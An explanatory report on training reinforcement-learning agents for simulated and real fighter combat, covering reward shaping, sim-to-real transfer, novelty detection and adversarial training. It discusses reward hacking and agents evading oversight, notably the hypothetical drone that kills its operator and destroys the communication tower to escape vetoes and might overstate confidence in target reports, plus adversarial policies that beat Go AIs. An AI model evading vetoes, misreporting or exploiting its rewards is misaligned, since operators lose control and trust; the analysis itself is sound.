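The laboratory built its system for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA competition that ran from 2019 to 2020 as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s one-on-one, using only guns. Lockheed Martin's team described its entry in detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023).

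The simulator gave each agent the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and even the opponent's remaining "health", with no sensor noise. The agent controlled the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator modelled each aircraft's gun as a cone two degrees wide extending from the nose, without simulating bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside the other's cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck", lost the fight.

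An untrained agent almost never points its nose within a degree of a moving jet by accident, so it would learn very little from a score based only on damage. Designers often add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, a method called reward shaping. Lockheed's team gave points for getting behind the opponent and closing on it, and took points away for flying low or overshooting. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend and can keep the agent from finding better solutions than the designers had in mind.

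Lockheed's agent had two levels. The lower level had three policies, each able to fight a whole engagement alone. The first tried to stay behind the opponent, which could do little to shake it off. The other two were "shooters" that sought gun positions from any direction. The aggressive shooter received up to twice as much reward for a close shot as for a distant one, while the conservative shooter received the same reward at any range within the gun's reach. The upper level was a selector that chose among the three policies ten times a second. Training took up to a month for the lower policies and up to a week for the selector, against 30 different opponents and earlier versions of the agent. The selector won at least as often as the best single policy against each opponent, and much more often against many of them.

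The same structure can coordinate several aircraft. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained separate fight and escape policies and a "commander" policy that chose between them for each aircraft. Unlike a real flight of CCAs, their aircraft stayed at one altitude and had perfect information. But a layered agent is useful to testers because they can log which policy was active when the aircraft turned.

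In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron had trained its agent on at least four billion examples over about five weeks, against a league of 102 other agents.

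These scores show that reinforcement learning can produce very good close-range flying and aiming when the agent knows exactly where everything is. Much of the success of Heron's agent came from holding a one-degree aim, which is far harder with real sensors that lag and lose track. The human wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of flight, which spared him the physical strain but also deprived him of the cues pilots get from it. The Next Web (2020) reported a warning that the winner could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

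Lockheed's team found that such performance can be fragile. When the same network received the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about one part in a million. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places in training, but the differences between a real aircraft and its simulation are far larger.

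Col. Daniel Javorsek, who ran Air Combat Evolution, estimated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* that even a finished system would need about ten years to get into a combat fighter such as the F-15. He thought it was more likely to go into an uncrewed aircraft, which looks right so far.

### Tactics that the scoring taught by accident

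Heron's agent won largely by flying aggressively at its opponent and shooting from steep angles, often nearly head-on. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or take shots at more than a set angle. The simulation left these rules out, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft broke them routinely. Banger said that years of following the rules had made him uncomfortable in those positions and that the AI exploited this. The agent had no such habits because near misses had no consequences for it.

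Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Over a test range with a crewed opponent, it's a serious collision risk. Banger said that in a war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot.

In earlier rounds, Heron's agents flew below the hard deck, the altitude floor, in almost half of their defensive fights. Heron aimed for zero violations in the final, and its agent stayed above the deck even when Banger tried to drag it down in the last fight.

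A penalty discourages an action but doesn't prevent it, because the agent will still take the action if the reward outweighs the penalty. In Lockheed's scheme, the penalty for flying low was close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at the 1,000-foot deck. For two of the three policies, a good gun position was worth 3 points, so an agent could still gain by following a target down to 1,300 feet, only 300 feet above a loss. That risk may be acceptable in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. On a real aircraft, a limit that must never be broken needs a separate system to enforce it.

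Pilots caught a similar problem when agents moved to the real X-62A. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says that in early test flights the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. An aircraft that arrives too fast has little time to aim and may overshoot or collide. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to range, so that the agent would slow down as it got nearer. Engineers put the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately at the next test events. It publishes no before-and-after figures, but the account is believable because a steadier approach should improve both aim and safety.

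This sort of correction depends on someone recognising that a manoeuvre is bad. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study of mission planning, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues point out that people who don't know a field may not notice undesirable behaviour, and so can't write a reward that discourages it. Lockheed's engineers had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recorded fights, and adjusted the rewards until the flying looked right. But reviewers can only object to what they see, and a few recordings out of billions of simulated fights may not include the worst ones.

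### How a reward sets the acceptable risk

Pilots can see an overshoot, but they are much less likely to notice that a reward has fixed how many aircraft the agent will sacrifice for a target. In an invented example, a target lies beyond a SAM zone, and designers score survival as +1, the loss of the aircraft as −1 and reaching the target as an extra *w*. If the agent crosses the zone, it survives 70% of the time and then reaches the target. If it diverts, it survives 98% of the time but doesn't reach the target.

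Crossing is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × *w*, which is 0.4 + 0.7*w*. Diverting is worth 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. The two are equal when *w* is 0.8.

| Value of *w* | Worth of crossing | Worth of diverting | Agent's choice | Aircraft lost in 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 | Divert | 2 |
| 0.79 | 0.953 | 0.96 | Divert | 2 |
| 0.81 | 0.967 | 0.96 | Cross | 30 |
| 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.96 | Cross | 30 |

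An engineer might fine-tune *w* from 0.79 to 0.81 because the agent seemed too cautious in a few test runs. That change would raise losses fifteenfold. In 100 sorties, crossing loses 28 more aircraft and reaches 70 targets, so an agent trained with *w* above 0.8 behaves as if a target were worth more than 0.4 of an aircraft, or $12 million at the Air Force's upper figure of roughly $30 million for a CCA. The trade may be a good one for a missile site that threatens a crewed strike force, but it would make no sense for an empty truck. A commander should make that decision for each mission, but if *w* is fixed, an engineer has already made it, perhaps a year earlier.

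Designers can leave this decision to a commander. They can train the agent on many values of *w* and include the current value in its observations, so that the commander can set it before take-off. They can also use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which Gorton and colleagues describe, to give separate scores for goals such as completing the mission, saving resources and limiting risk. Or the commander could set a limit, such as a 5% chance of loss, and let the agent pursue the target only within it. A limit would be easier to explain to a pilot than a weight, since few people know intuitively what a weight of 0.8 means.

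All of these depend on the survival estimates from a simulator. If the real chance of surviving the crossing were 50% instead of 70%, crossing would make sense only for *w* above 1.92. An agent trained with *w* set to 1 would still cross and lose half the aircraft, even though the targets wouldn't justify those losses under its own scoring.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a badly chosen reward also involves SAM sites. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) recounts a talk that Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated drone tasked with destroying SAM sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. In his account, training rewarded the drone for destroying sites and took away points for a no-go, so it attacked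 the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story spread quickly, and the Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the Society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. Navy Times (2023) quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

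The story is therefore no evidence that a military drone has ever turned on its operator, even in simulation, or that one is likely to. It does illustrate a real weakness in penalties, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids five of the strikes. An obedient agent scores 50. One that kills the operator and strikes every site scores 100 minus the penalty, so with a penalty of 30 it still comes out ahead, with 70. Raising the penalty to 60 makes obedience the better choice, until the agent finds that destroying the tower also lets it score 100, without a penalty.

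Learning systems do find gaps of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from researchers' own work, including one in which a system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. It separates cases where a system meets its reward as written but not as intended from cases where it breaks limits that the developers thought the training environment imposed. Hamilton's drone would have needed both kinds of mistake. Its reward was set up so that a veto lowered its score. An agent can't learn to attack something that its simulator doesn't contain, so the simulator would also have had to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and let it keep scoring afterwards.

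The imaginary drone also had a bad rule for lost communications, since it could fire once nobody was able to say no. If every shot needs a positive approval, and permission lapses when the link fails, the drone gains nothing by destroying the tower. This removes the incentive more reliably than another penalty would, but an agent could still find subtler ways to get more strikes approved. If it writes its own target reports, it might learn to overstate its confidence, and it could easily learn this in a simulator with a simplified operator.

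### Evading missiles in many different simulations

A reward for missile evasion looks simpler, since the aircraft either survives or doesn't. In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) trained three policies for different stages of an encounter and tested them on a simulated F-16. The aircraft survived about 81% of the time across a range of missile speeds, directions and detection distances, and about 85% when it detected the missile earlier. Those are good results for manoeuvring alone, but they depend on the aircraft being able to observe or estimate the missile's position and velocity. An aircraft that relied on its radar warning receiver would probably do worse.

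An agent can learn other responses besides evasion. RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* describes simulations in which a strike aircraft learned to work with jammers or decoys against a SAM. RAND also found that the simpler learning algorithms could be inefficient and prone to "learning collapse", in which an agent loses skills it had gained.

Any simulator will be wrong in some respects. The real aircraft may be heavier than the model, its engine may respond more slowly, and its sensor data may arrive late. An agent trained on one exact model can learn to depend on that model's errors. This causes the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the agent behaves in simulation and in the real aircraft.

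Domain randomisation is a common way to narrow the gap between simulation and the real aircraft. Engineers train the agent in many simulations, each with slightly different values for properties such as weight, drag, delays and sensor error. If the simulated controls always respond after exactly 0.1 seconds, the agent may learn to time its corrections to that delay and then overcorrect in a real aircraft that takes 0.2 seconds. If the delay varies from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds in training, the agent has to learn corrections that work across that range, which includes the real aircraft's delay.

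Engineers have to choose what to vary and by how much. Too narrow a range may leave out the real aircraft, while too wide a range can make the agent too cautious, because it must allow for conditions that will never occur. Averages can also mislead. An agent that always survives in 95 of 100 simulated conditions and never in the other five scores 95%, which beats one that survives 94% of the time in every condition. If the real aircraft resembles one of those five conditions, the higher-scoring agent is much worse. Randomisation also covers only the quantities that someone thought to vary, so it doesn't cover a threat that works in a different way.

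Pope and colleagues listed domain randomisation and imperfect information as future work after AlphaDogfight. In 2025 Lockheed Martin used randomised training for agents that flew a real jet.

### Have Remy

Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked throughout 2025 with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on a project called Have Remy. They wanted to find out whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations would fly the same way in the X-62A.

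The students defined a missile-evasion scenario, and Lockheed's engineers produced dozens of agents. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that training took hours and used billions of simulated missions. First Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the agents train on so many missions because they have to adapt to all the variations, in the hope that the real world falls somewhere among them. The best agents moved from low-fidelity simulations, which run fast but leave out much of the physics, to medium- and then high-fidelity ones. At the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air.

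At least five agents went on to fly a jet in about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California in autumn 2025. The students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the aircraft. A crew of two took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent, and pressed "go". The agent then responded to a simulated missile until the jet escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control and set up the next run. They could also disengage the agent at any time, according to The Aviationist.

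Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, each a planned condition flown to collect a particular piece of evidence. If five agents shared them equally, each flew about 20. That is enough to expose a large mismatch with the simulation but could easily miss one that rarely appears.

The flights tested whether the team's method carried the agents' behaviour from simulation to the aircraft, and Wang, Lockheed's Matthew Beard and the fighter pilot Capt. Young Wu all agreed that it did. All three stressed that they weren't testing whether the agents avoided every missile, and some scenarios made escape impossible. News coverage, however, presented the flights as a successful escape. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, as saying that the aircraft responded "in a tactically appropriate way" without any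 action by the pilot.

This result is useful because without such transfer the billions of simulated missions would reveal little about the real jet. But it mainly concerns how the aircraft flies. The missile was simulated even in the flight tests, so they did not show whether real sensors would have detected a real launch in time, or whether the simulated missile behaved like a real one.

Lockheed Martin says its engineers could also recreate in simulation what an agent had done in flight, then correct it and send an update to the aircraft within hours. Fast repairs are useful in a test programme, but each update produces a slightly different agent from the one the crew had just flown.

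Most of the flying looked familiar. Wu described agents rolling the aircraft through 180 degrees and pulling, or weaving from side to side, but sometimes they did things he didn't recognise as a traditional evasion technique. Wang, who called one of the flights "extremely nauseating", recalled an agent that needed to turn left. Instead of banking left and pulling, as a pilot would, it banked right and pushed, which swung the jet left on the outside of the turn, lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive.

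Pilots avoid such turns partly because people tolerate negative g badly and partly because fighters can bear less load in that direction. The first reason doesn't apply to an uncrewed jet, so the agent may have found a good manoeuvre that human pilots have little reason to use. It may also have exploited an error in the simulated missile. Engineers could check by repeating the run with a different missile model to see whether the advantage remains.

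Even if the manoeuvre is sound, it makes supervision harder, because a pilot who sees a CCA bank right will expect it to go right. If another aircraft is on the left, the pilot may not realise that a veto is needed until the CCA and that aircraft are already converging.

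## Preparing for threats nobody anticipated

An agent trains only against simulated missiles, radars and opponents, while real air defences keep changing. When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, Serbian crews relied heavily on missiles and guns, which forced NATO aircraft to fly higher than planned and made targets hard to find. The crews also limited their radar transmissions, which NATO had not expected. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) uses this campaign as an example of several novelties that people had to deal with on the spot.

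Most of that team worked at a US Navy research centre, as part of SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on AI that has to cope with novelty. SAIL-ON sorted novelties into eight kinds according to which part of the world changes. The team applied these categories to a simulation in which an agent flies a fighter that must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two SAM launchers.

| What changes | Example in the fighter scenario |
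|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town or an embassy stands near the target |
| Actors with their own goals | The missiles have a longer range, or there are more launchers |
| Actions | A launcher can now move, or turns out to be a decoy |
| Relations | A launcher sits on more difficult terrain, or a sensor sends no data |
| Interactions | A launcher moves towards the fighter, or a sensor sends false data |
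| Rules | A no-fire zone appears, or every order to fire takes effect late |
| Goals | A launcher's crew stops guarding the store and hunts the fighter |
| Events | An enemy fighter arrives in the middle of the mission |

In a case the team describes, the missiles' range increases, but the agent doesn't register the change and keeps sending aircraft that the missiles destroy. Other changes are new in a strict sense but hardly matter. For example, a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent's model has a limit of 50 probably won't affect the outcome.

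### What the agent receives when the defence changes

The agent receives only sensor data, in which a change may look odd, look familiar or not show up at all.

If a new radar's signal matches no library entry, software that must pick an entry will pick the nearest one, and the agent will plan around the wrong weapon. If the nearest match is a missile that reaches 50 kilometres and the real one reaches 60, the agent may patrol at 55 kilometres, within the real missile's range. Labelling the signal "unknown" is better, but only if the agent trained with unknown signals, because a neural network outputs a command for any input, even one unlike anything in its training.

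A known system that the enemy uses in a new way is harder to notice, because each reading looks normal. Suppose a missile crew tracks an aircraft with another site's radar and switches on its own radar only at the end. The aircraft's receiver identifies the crew's radar correctly, but with ten seconds left instead of forty. An agent that learned to respond to this radar with a gentle turn will use up the time it needed for a hard one.

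Decoys differ from random errors because the enemy chooses them for their effect. An agent that reacts to every threat signal is easy to draw off its route, but one that learns to discount a signal after five decoys may ignore the sixth when it is real.

Radar warning receivers sometimes report threats that aren't there (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*), and this can happen without any enemy action. If a missile follows every warning in the simulator, the agent learns to make a maximum-rate turn at every warning, and on a real patrol it would burn much of its fuel doing so.

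Search, an Air Force test pilot, also lists faults in the sensors that look for other aircraft. A fighter's radar can be ambiguous about a target's distance and speed, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that barely contrasts with the sky. The agent then receives a wrong position or no target at all, and it cannot tell a lost target from an empty sky. A frozen sensor is worse, because it keeps reporting a plausible distance while the target gets closer.

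When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the aircraft must work out its position from its own measured accelerations and turns. Search reports that the error grows by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, or about 3 kilometres after two hours. The agent still receives precise-looking coordinates, so it can cross a border while its map shows it on the right side. If two CCAs each drifted that far in opposite directions, they would place the same radar at points 6 kilometres apart and might report it as two radars.

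Accurate data can also mislead an agent if the opponent has changed tactics. For example, a missile crew may start holding its fire until an aircraft has flown past and has a long way to retreat. The agent's inputs are still correct, but what it learned about how crews behave is out of date.

### Hidden information and drift

A problem is partially observable when the agent can't determine the true situation from its current inputs. A launcher that stopped transmitting ten minutes ago and can drive at 40 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within nearly 7 kilometres of where it was. An agent that acts only on current readings will treat the launcher as gone. The agent needs a memory, either inside the network or in a separate map that records how old and how uncertain each entry is.

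Designers can also hide information from an agent by leaving it out of the inputs. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) proposes an agent that receives the relative distance, speed and angle of only the nearest detected target. Such an agent would receive nothing about a second fighter slightly further away, even if that fighter was about to shoot.

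Software can deal with hidden information by listing possible explanations and giving each a probability. When new data arrive, it multiplies each probability by how likely those data would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. This works well when the list covers every possibility, but an explanation that nobody listed has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

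An invented example shows the effect of adding a spare entry for "something else" to the software's list of known radars. The software gives radar type A a probability of 60%, type B 39% and something else 1%. It then receives a signal that type A would produce once in 1,000 times, type B twice in 1,000 and something else, by a rough guess, 200 times in 1,000. The probability of something else rises to about 59%. Without the spare entry, the software would have given type B 57% and type A 43%. The weakness is the guess of 200 in 1,000, because nobody knows what an unknown radar's signal is likely to look like.

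Drift is a gradual change in what the inputs imply, for example as engines wear or as an enemy updates its radar software or slowly improves its decoys. No single step looks new, so if engineers recalibrate a detector on each week's flights, it will end up classifying every step as normal. To catch drift, they also have to compare new flights with the original training data.

### Perfect information and real sensors

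Most of these difficulties were absent from the X-62A flights. Search explains that the opponent's aircraft sent the agent its own data in a message of fewer than 100 numbers. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who manages DARPA's newer flights, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. Real sensors may produce megabits of data per second, and designers must decide how to condense it. The newer flights are meant to close this gap by requiring agents to use an ordinary F-16's sensors.

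Search presents a small simulator called Tunnel that lets researchers and mission planners try out sensors and missions in days instead of months. A simulated F-16 flies down a corridor about 2.8 kilometres long and four wingspans wide, using measured distances to the walls. Search then reports a week-long trade study, which is a comparison of design options.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning on nine distance readings sometimes reached the end, but not reliably. A network with memory did no better than one without, and adding the aircraft's own speed and attitude to the inputs made both worse. Reinforcement learning failed when given many more readings. An agent trained to copy an autopilot reached the end reliably, but one trained to copy a simple hand-built controller did not, even though the controller itself reached the end reliably.

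In a second version, Search added missile zones, terrain and a map of enemy sites, and removed satellite navigation. A conventional route planner and autopilot flew the aircraft, with no neural network. With a correct map, the aircraft reached the goal reliably. With an outdated map, it sometimes flew into a missile zone because its forward-looking camera had not picked up the new sites.

The study is weak evidence about which training method is best, because its simulator was crude and reinforcement learning has succeeded at much harder flying. The result with the outdated map is more useful. A better-trained agent could not have avoided the zones missing from the map either, because the sensors didn't show them. An agent can only allow for such zones by keeping a safety margin for missile sites it may have missed.

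Search also notes how little error aviation tolerates. US Air Force Test Center guidance rates one failure in 10 as a high likelihood, one in 10,000 as medium and one in 10 million as negligible. An agent that copes with 90% of surprises fails in one of every 10, so its likelihood of failure still counts as high.

### Training on more kinds of trouble

The simplest preparation is to simulate a wider range of problems. Domain randomisation varies quantities such as weight and delay, and engineers can also vary the structure of the scenario. They can add radars missing from the threat library, false missile warnings, missiles that trigger no warning, sensors that freeze and position readings that drift.

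This method prepares the agent for surprises that someone has imagined. It may also help with ones nobody has imagined, if the agent learns habits that don't depend on the details, such as keeping enough speed and room to turn. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents in SAIL-ON kept performing well without adapting, because their approach didn't depend on whatever had changed.

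High scores before a change are a poor guide to which agents will keep performing well after it. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested 30 fixed strategies for a simple game of cooperation and betrayal under 20 changes to its payoffs, and ten poker strategies under five changes to the rules. Performance barely fell for some strategies and collapsed for others. They kept the strategies fixed because updating a system already in use may be impossible or too slow, as it is for an aircraft mid-sortie.

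### Opponents trained to beat one agent

An enemy will look for surprises that work, so random variation isn't enough. In adversarial training, engineers freeze the agent and train an opponent solely to beat it. They then train the agent against that opponent and repeat the process.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games, although they played so badly that amateurs could beat them. Their usual trick led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then fail to detect that it was in danger. Human experts could copy the trick, and it also worked against other strong Go programs without retraining.

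In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, but a new one, trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo, beat it in 91% of games with a different trick. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing as the program won 81% of games. The third defence, a different type of neural network, also failed.

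Go should be an easy game in which to prepare a program for unexpected strategies, because every legal move is known and the program sees the whole board. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, which many fighter agents also train with, leaves Go programs vulnerable to such strategies because they never meet an opponent that plays differently from themselves.

Results from other games are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat an agent that was no longer learning. The new opponent won more than 90% of the time against agents from one simple two-player method, but agents trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to beat. In the strategy game StarCraft II, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports attacks through units that belong to neither side. When the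 researchers retrained the victims against known attackers, the training never settled and the victims got worse at their normal task.

An enemy can also take options away. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) covers mostly small card games in which an adversary removes some of the agent's possible moves. In versions of one poker game, removing well-chosen moves was 2.2 times as effective as removing random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective when it had 5,531. The agents did not recover with more training. A jammer that cuts off a sensor just when the agent relies on it would have a similar effect.

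The Go attackers could run the victim's network on any position they liked. An enemy air force would need a captured CCA, stolen software or observations of many flights, so keeping the agent secret helps. But the same trick also worked on other Go programs, so an enemy might find weaknesses by practising on an agent of its own. Adversarial training is still worth doing because it removes known weaknesses and makes new ones harder to find, but it can't show that none are left.

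### Recognising the unfamiliar

If training can't cover everything, the aircraft needs a way to detect unfamiliar conditions. One method is to train several networks on different samples of the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions usually differ more where the networks had fewer training examples. But because all the networks learned from the same simulator, they may make the same wrong prediction about something the simulator left out.

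Another type of detector learns to predict what comes next from the current readings and the agent's last command, then raises an alarm when what happens differs too much from the prediction. Researchers often evaluate detectors by how reliably they give higher anomaly scores to abnormal moments than to normal ones. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. The best scores were 0.999 for random noise and 0.998 for missing readings. For delayed readings, a normal hazard on a real aircraft, the best score was only 0.697, and it was 0.636 when the craft responded differently to just one of its commands.

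The detector with the best average score was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its designers had set its threshold at the highest reading from normal flights, so it took an average of 272 steps to react to a fault, which would be more than five seconds for an agent that moves its controls 50 times a second. The fastest detector took about one second on average but was worse at telling faults from normal flight.

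In November the same researchers compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The best scored 0.958, but when set to catch 95% of abnormal moments, it also raised an alarm in 12.8% of normal ones. Under a less careful scoring method, eight of the fifteen appeared to detect a fault in runs where nothing had gone wrong, because their readings rose gradually as a run went on. A supplier's detection figures are therefore of little use unless the buyer knows how the supplier measured them.

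Some monitors do well on physical robots. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks 50 times a second and detected 89% of abnormal runs in 78 trials on real hardware. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that learns from only successful runs and a task description. It caught over 97% of unknown failures in robots that handle objects.

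These results are encouraging for faults in the aircraft itself, such as a damaged wing, because a monitor can detect within moments that the jet is responding differently. But an approaching missile doesn't affect the jet's motion until it hits, so a monitor also has to model radars, missiles and enemy behaviour, which are much harder to predict.

### Adapting to a novelty

DARPA's *SAIL-ON* programme aimed to develop agents that adapt to surprises by themselves. It ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams designing agents and six designing tests. The agent designers didn't know the surprises in advance. In a typical trial, an agent played a long series of games, and at some undisclosed point the testers permanently changed something. They then measured how soon the agent noticed, how often it had raised a false alarm before the change and how much of its performance it recovered.

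Holder and colleagues concluded that reacting well did not depend directly on detecting the novelty accurately. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results from the board game Monopoly that fit this conclusion. One agent won about 76% of its games before any novelty was introduced. It detected only 32% of one set of hard novelties but won 82% of those games, while it detected 48% of another set and won just 29%. A detection score alone is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will cope.

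The programme's military experiment is closer to a CCA's task. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, a 2024 conference paper by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes simulated aircraft sent to destroy a target while avoiding a SAM. The agent, HYDRA, planned with a written model of the world instead of a neural network. After each battle, it compared the expected result with the actual one. If they differed too much, it tried small changes to its model, such as a longer missile range, until its predictions matched what had happened. It then used the new model in the next battle.

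When the testers increased the missile's range in their most detailed simulator, a version of the agent that couldn't adapt lost its aircraft every time. With HYDRA, 64% of aircraft survived, but they destroyed the target in only 9% of battles. In battles before any novelty was introduced, HYDRA falsely reported one 22% of the time and succeeded 78% of the time, against 100% for the version that couldn't adapt. When the target became harder to destroy, HYDRA raised the success rate from zero to 64%.

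HYDRA sometimes adapted for the wrong reason. When advanced enemy fighters appeared in a simpler simulator, HYDRA often inferred that the SAM's range had grown and chose a wider route, which happened to avoid the fighters too. If the fighters had been somewhere else, the same mistake could have sent the aircraft straight to them.

This kind of adaptation can help on the next sortie, but not on the one that first encounters something new. HYDRA had to finish a battle, and often lose an aircraft, before it could learn anything. Revising the model then took about 7 to 74 seconds in the simpler simulator, and a missile may arrive in 40 seconds. Chao and colleagues list adapting during the mission as future work.

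Retraining a neural network in the air looks even less practical. Reinforcement learning typically needs millions of attempts, as Holder and colleagues note, and it would leave the aircraft with an untested agent. A more cautious approach is to let the software update facts in flight, such as a missile's estimated range or a launcher's position, but keep the policy that uses them fixed.

### The false-alarm problem

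Suppose a detector checks for novelty once a second during a two-hour sortie, and 0.1% of its checks give a false alarm. That makes 7,200 checks and an average of 7.2 false alarms per sortie. Suppose also that a real novelty appears once in 20 sorties and the detector catches 90% of them. Over 20 sorties, pilots would get an average of 144 false alarms and 0.9 real ones. Only about 1 alarm in 160 would be real, so most pilots would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

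For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 160,000 checks. Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the aircraft reacts, but this helps less than it might seem to, because the causes of false alarms, such as unusual weather, tend to last more than a second and so produce false alarms in clusters. It also delays the aircraft's reaction by two seconds.

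False-alarm rates from robotics can look better than they are because they are measured per run rather than per sortie. Munn and colleagues tuned their monitor in simulation so that only 0.5% of normal runs produced a false alarm. If a run lasted 20 seconds, a two-hour sortie would equal 360 runs and produce almost two false alarms on average.

The share of real alarms also depends on how common novelties are. In the first days of a war, when an enemy reveals equipment and tactics it had held back, aircraft might meet one on every sortie. The same detector would then give 7.2 false alarms and 0.9 real ones per sortie, so 1 alarm in 9 would be real. Pilots who had learned to ignore the detector in peacetime would then be ignoring useful warnings.

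With 160 false alarms for each real one, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit when it is real is more than 160 times the cost when it is false. If a response saves a $30 million CCA half the time when the alarm is real, its average benefit is $15 million, so it is worth making if each false alarm costs less than about $94,000. Recording more data, alerting the pilot or moving slightly further from a suspect radar costs far less than that. Abandoning a patrol that protects a crewed aircraft may cost more.

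In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for simulated robot arms. They returned to saved moments in each run and tried different responses from the same point. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a moment from which carrying on offered a reasonable chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery move as a second option raised the number to 34. Even a detector that stopped every failure immediately was worth using only if it interrupted fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs. The real monitors passed on standard measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none did better than never intervening once the researchers counted the harm from acting. The harms are different for a fighter, but buyers should ask for the same comparison.

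### When every response is dangerous

A warehouse robot can stop when its monitor raises an alarm. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a walking robot that switches to a special balancing controller when its normal one may be about to fail. Under the hardest shoves, the monitor gave warning an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's body hit the ground. This works because balancing is nearly always the right response.

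A fighter near missile sites has no fallback manoeuvre that is reliably safe. Slowing down leaves it with less energy to turn, and climbing exposes it to radars farther away. Turning for home takes several seconds and may take it over unmapped defences. The backup manoeuvres that keep an aircraft from hitting the ground don't account for missiles.

Planners can look for a response that is tolerable under every explanation they consider plausible. In the invented sortie from earlier, the first CCA has just detected an unknown radar ahead. The table gives made-up chances of losing the aircraft.

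| Response | Radar belongs to a missile site | Radar is a decoy meant to steer aircraft into a trap | Receiver is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the patrol | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Fly straight home | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Go back along the route already flown | 8% | 4% | 1% |

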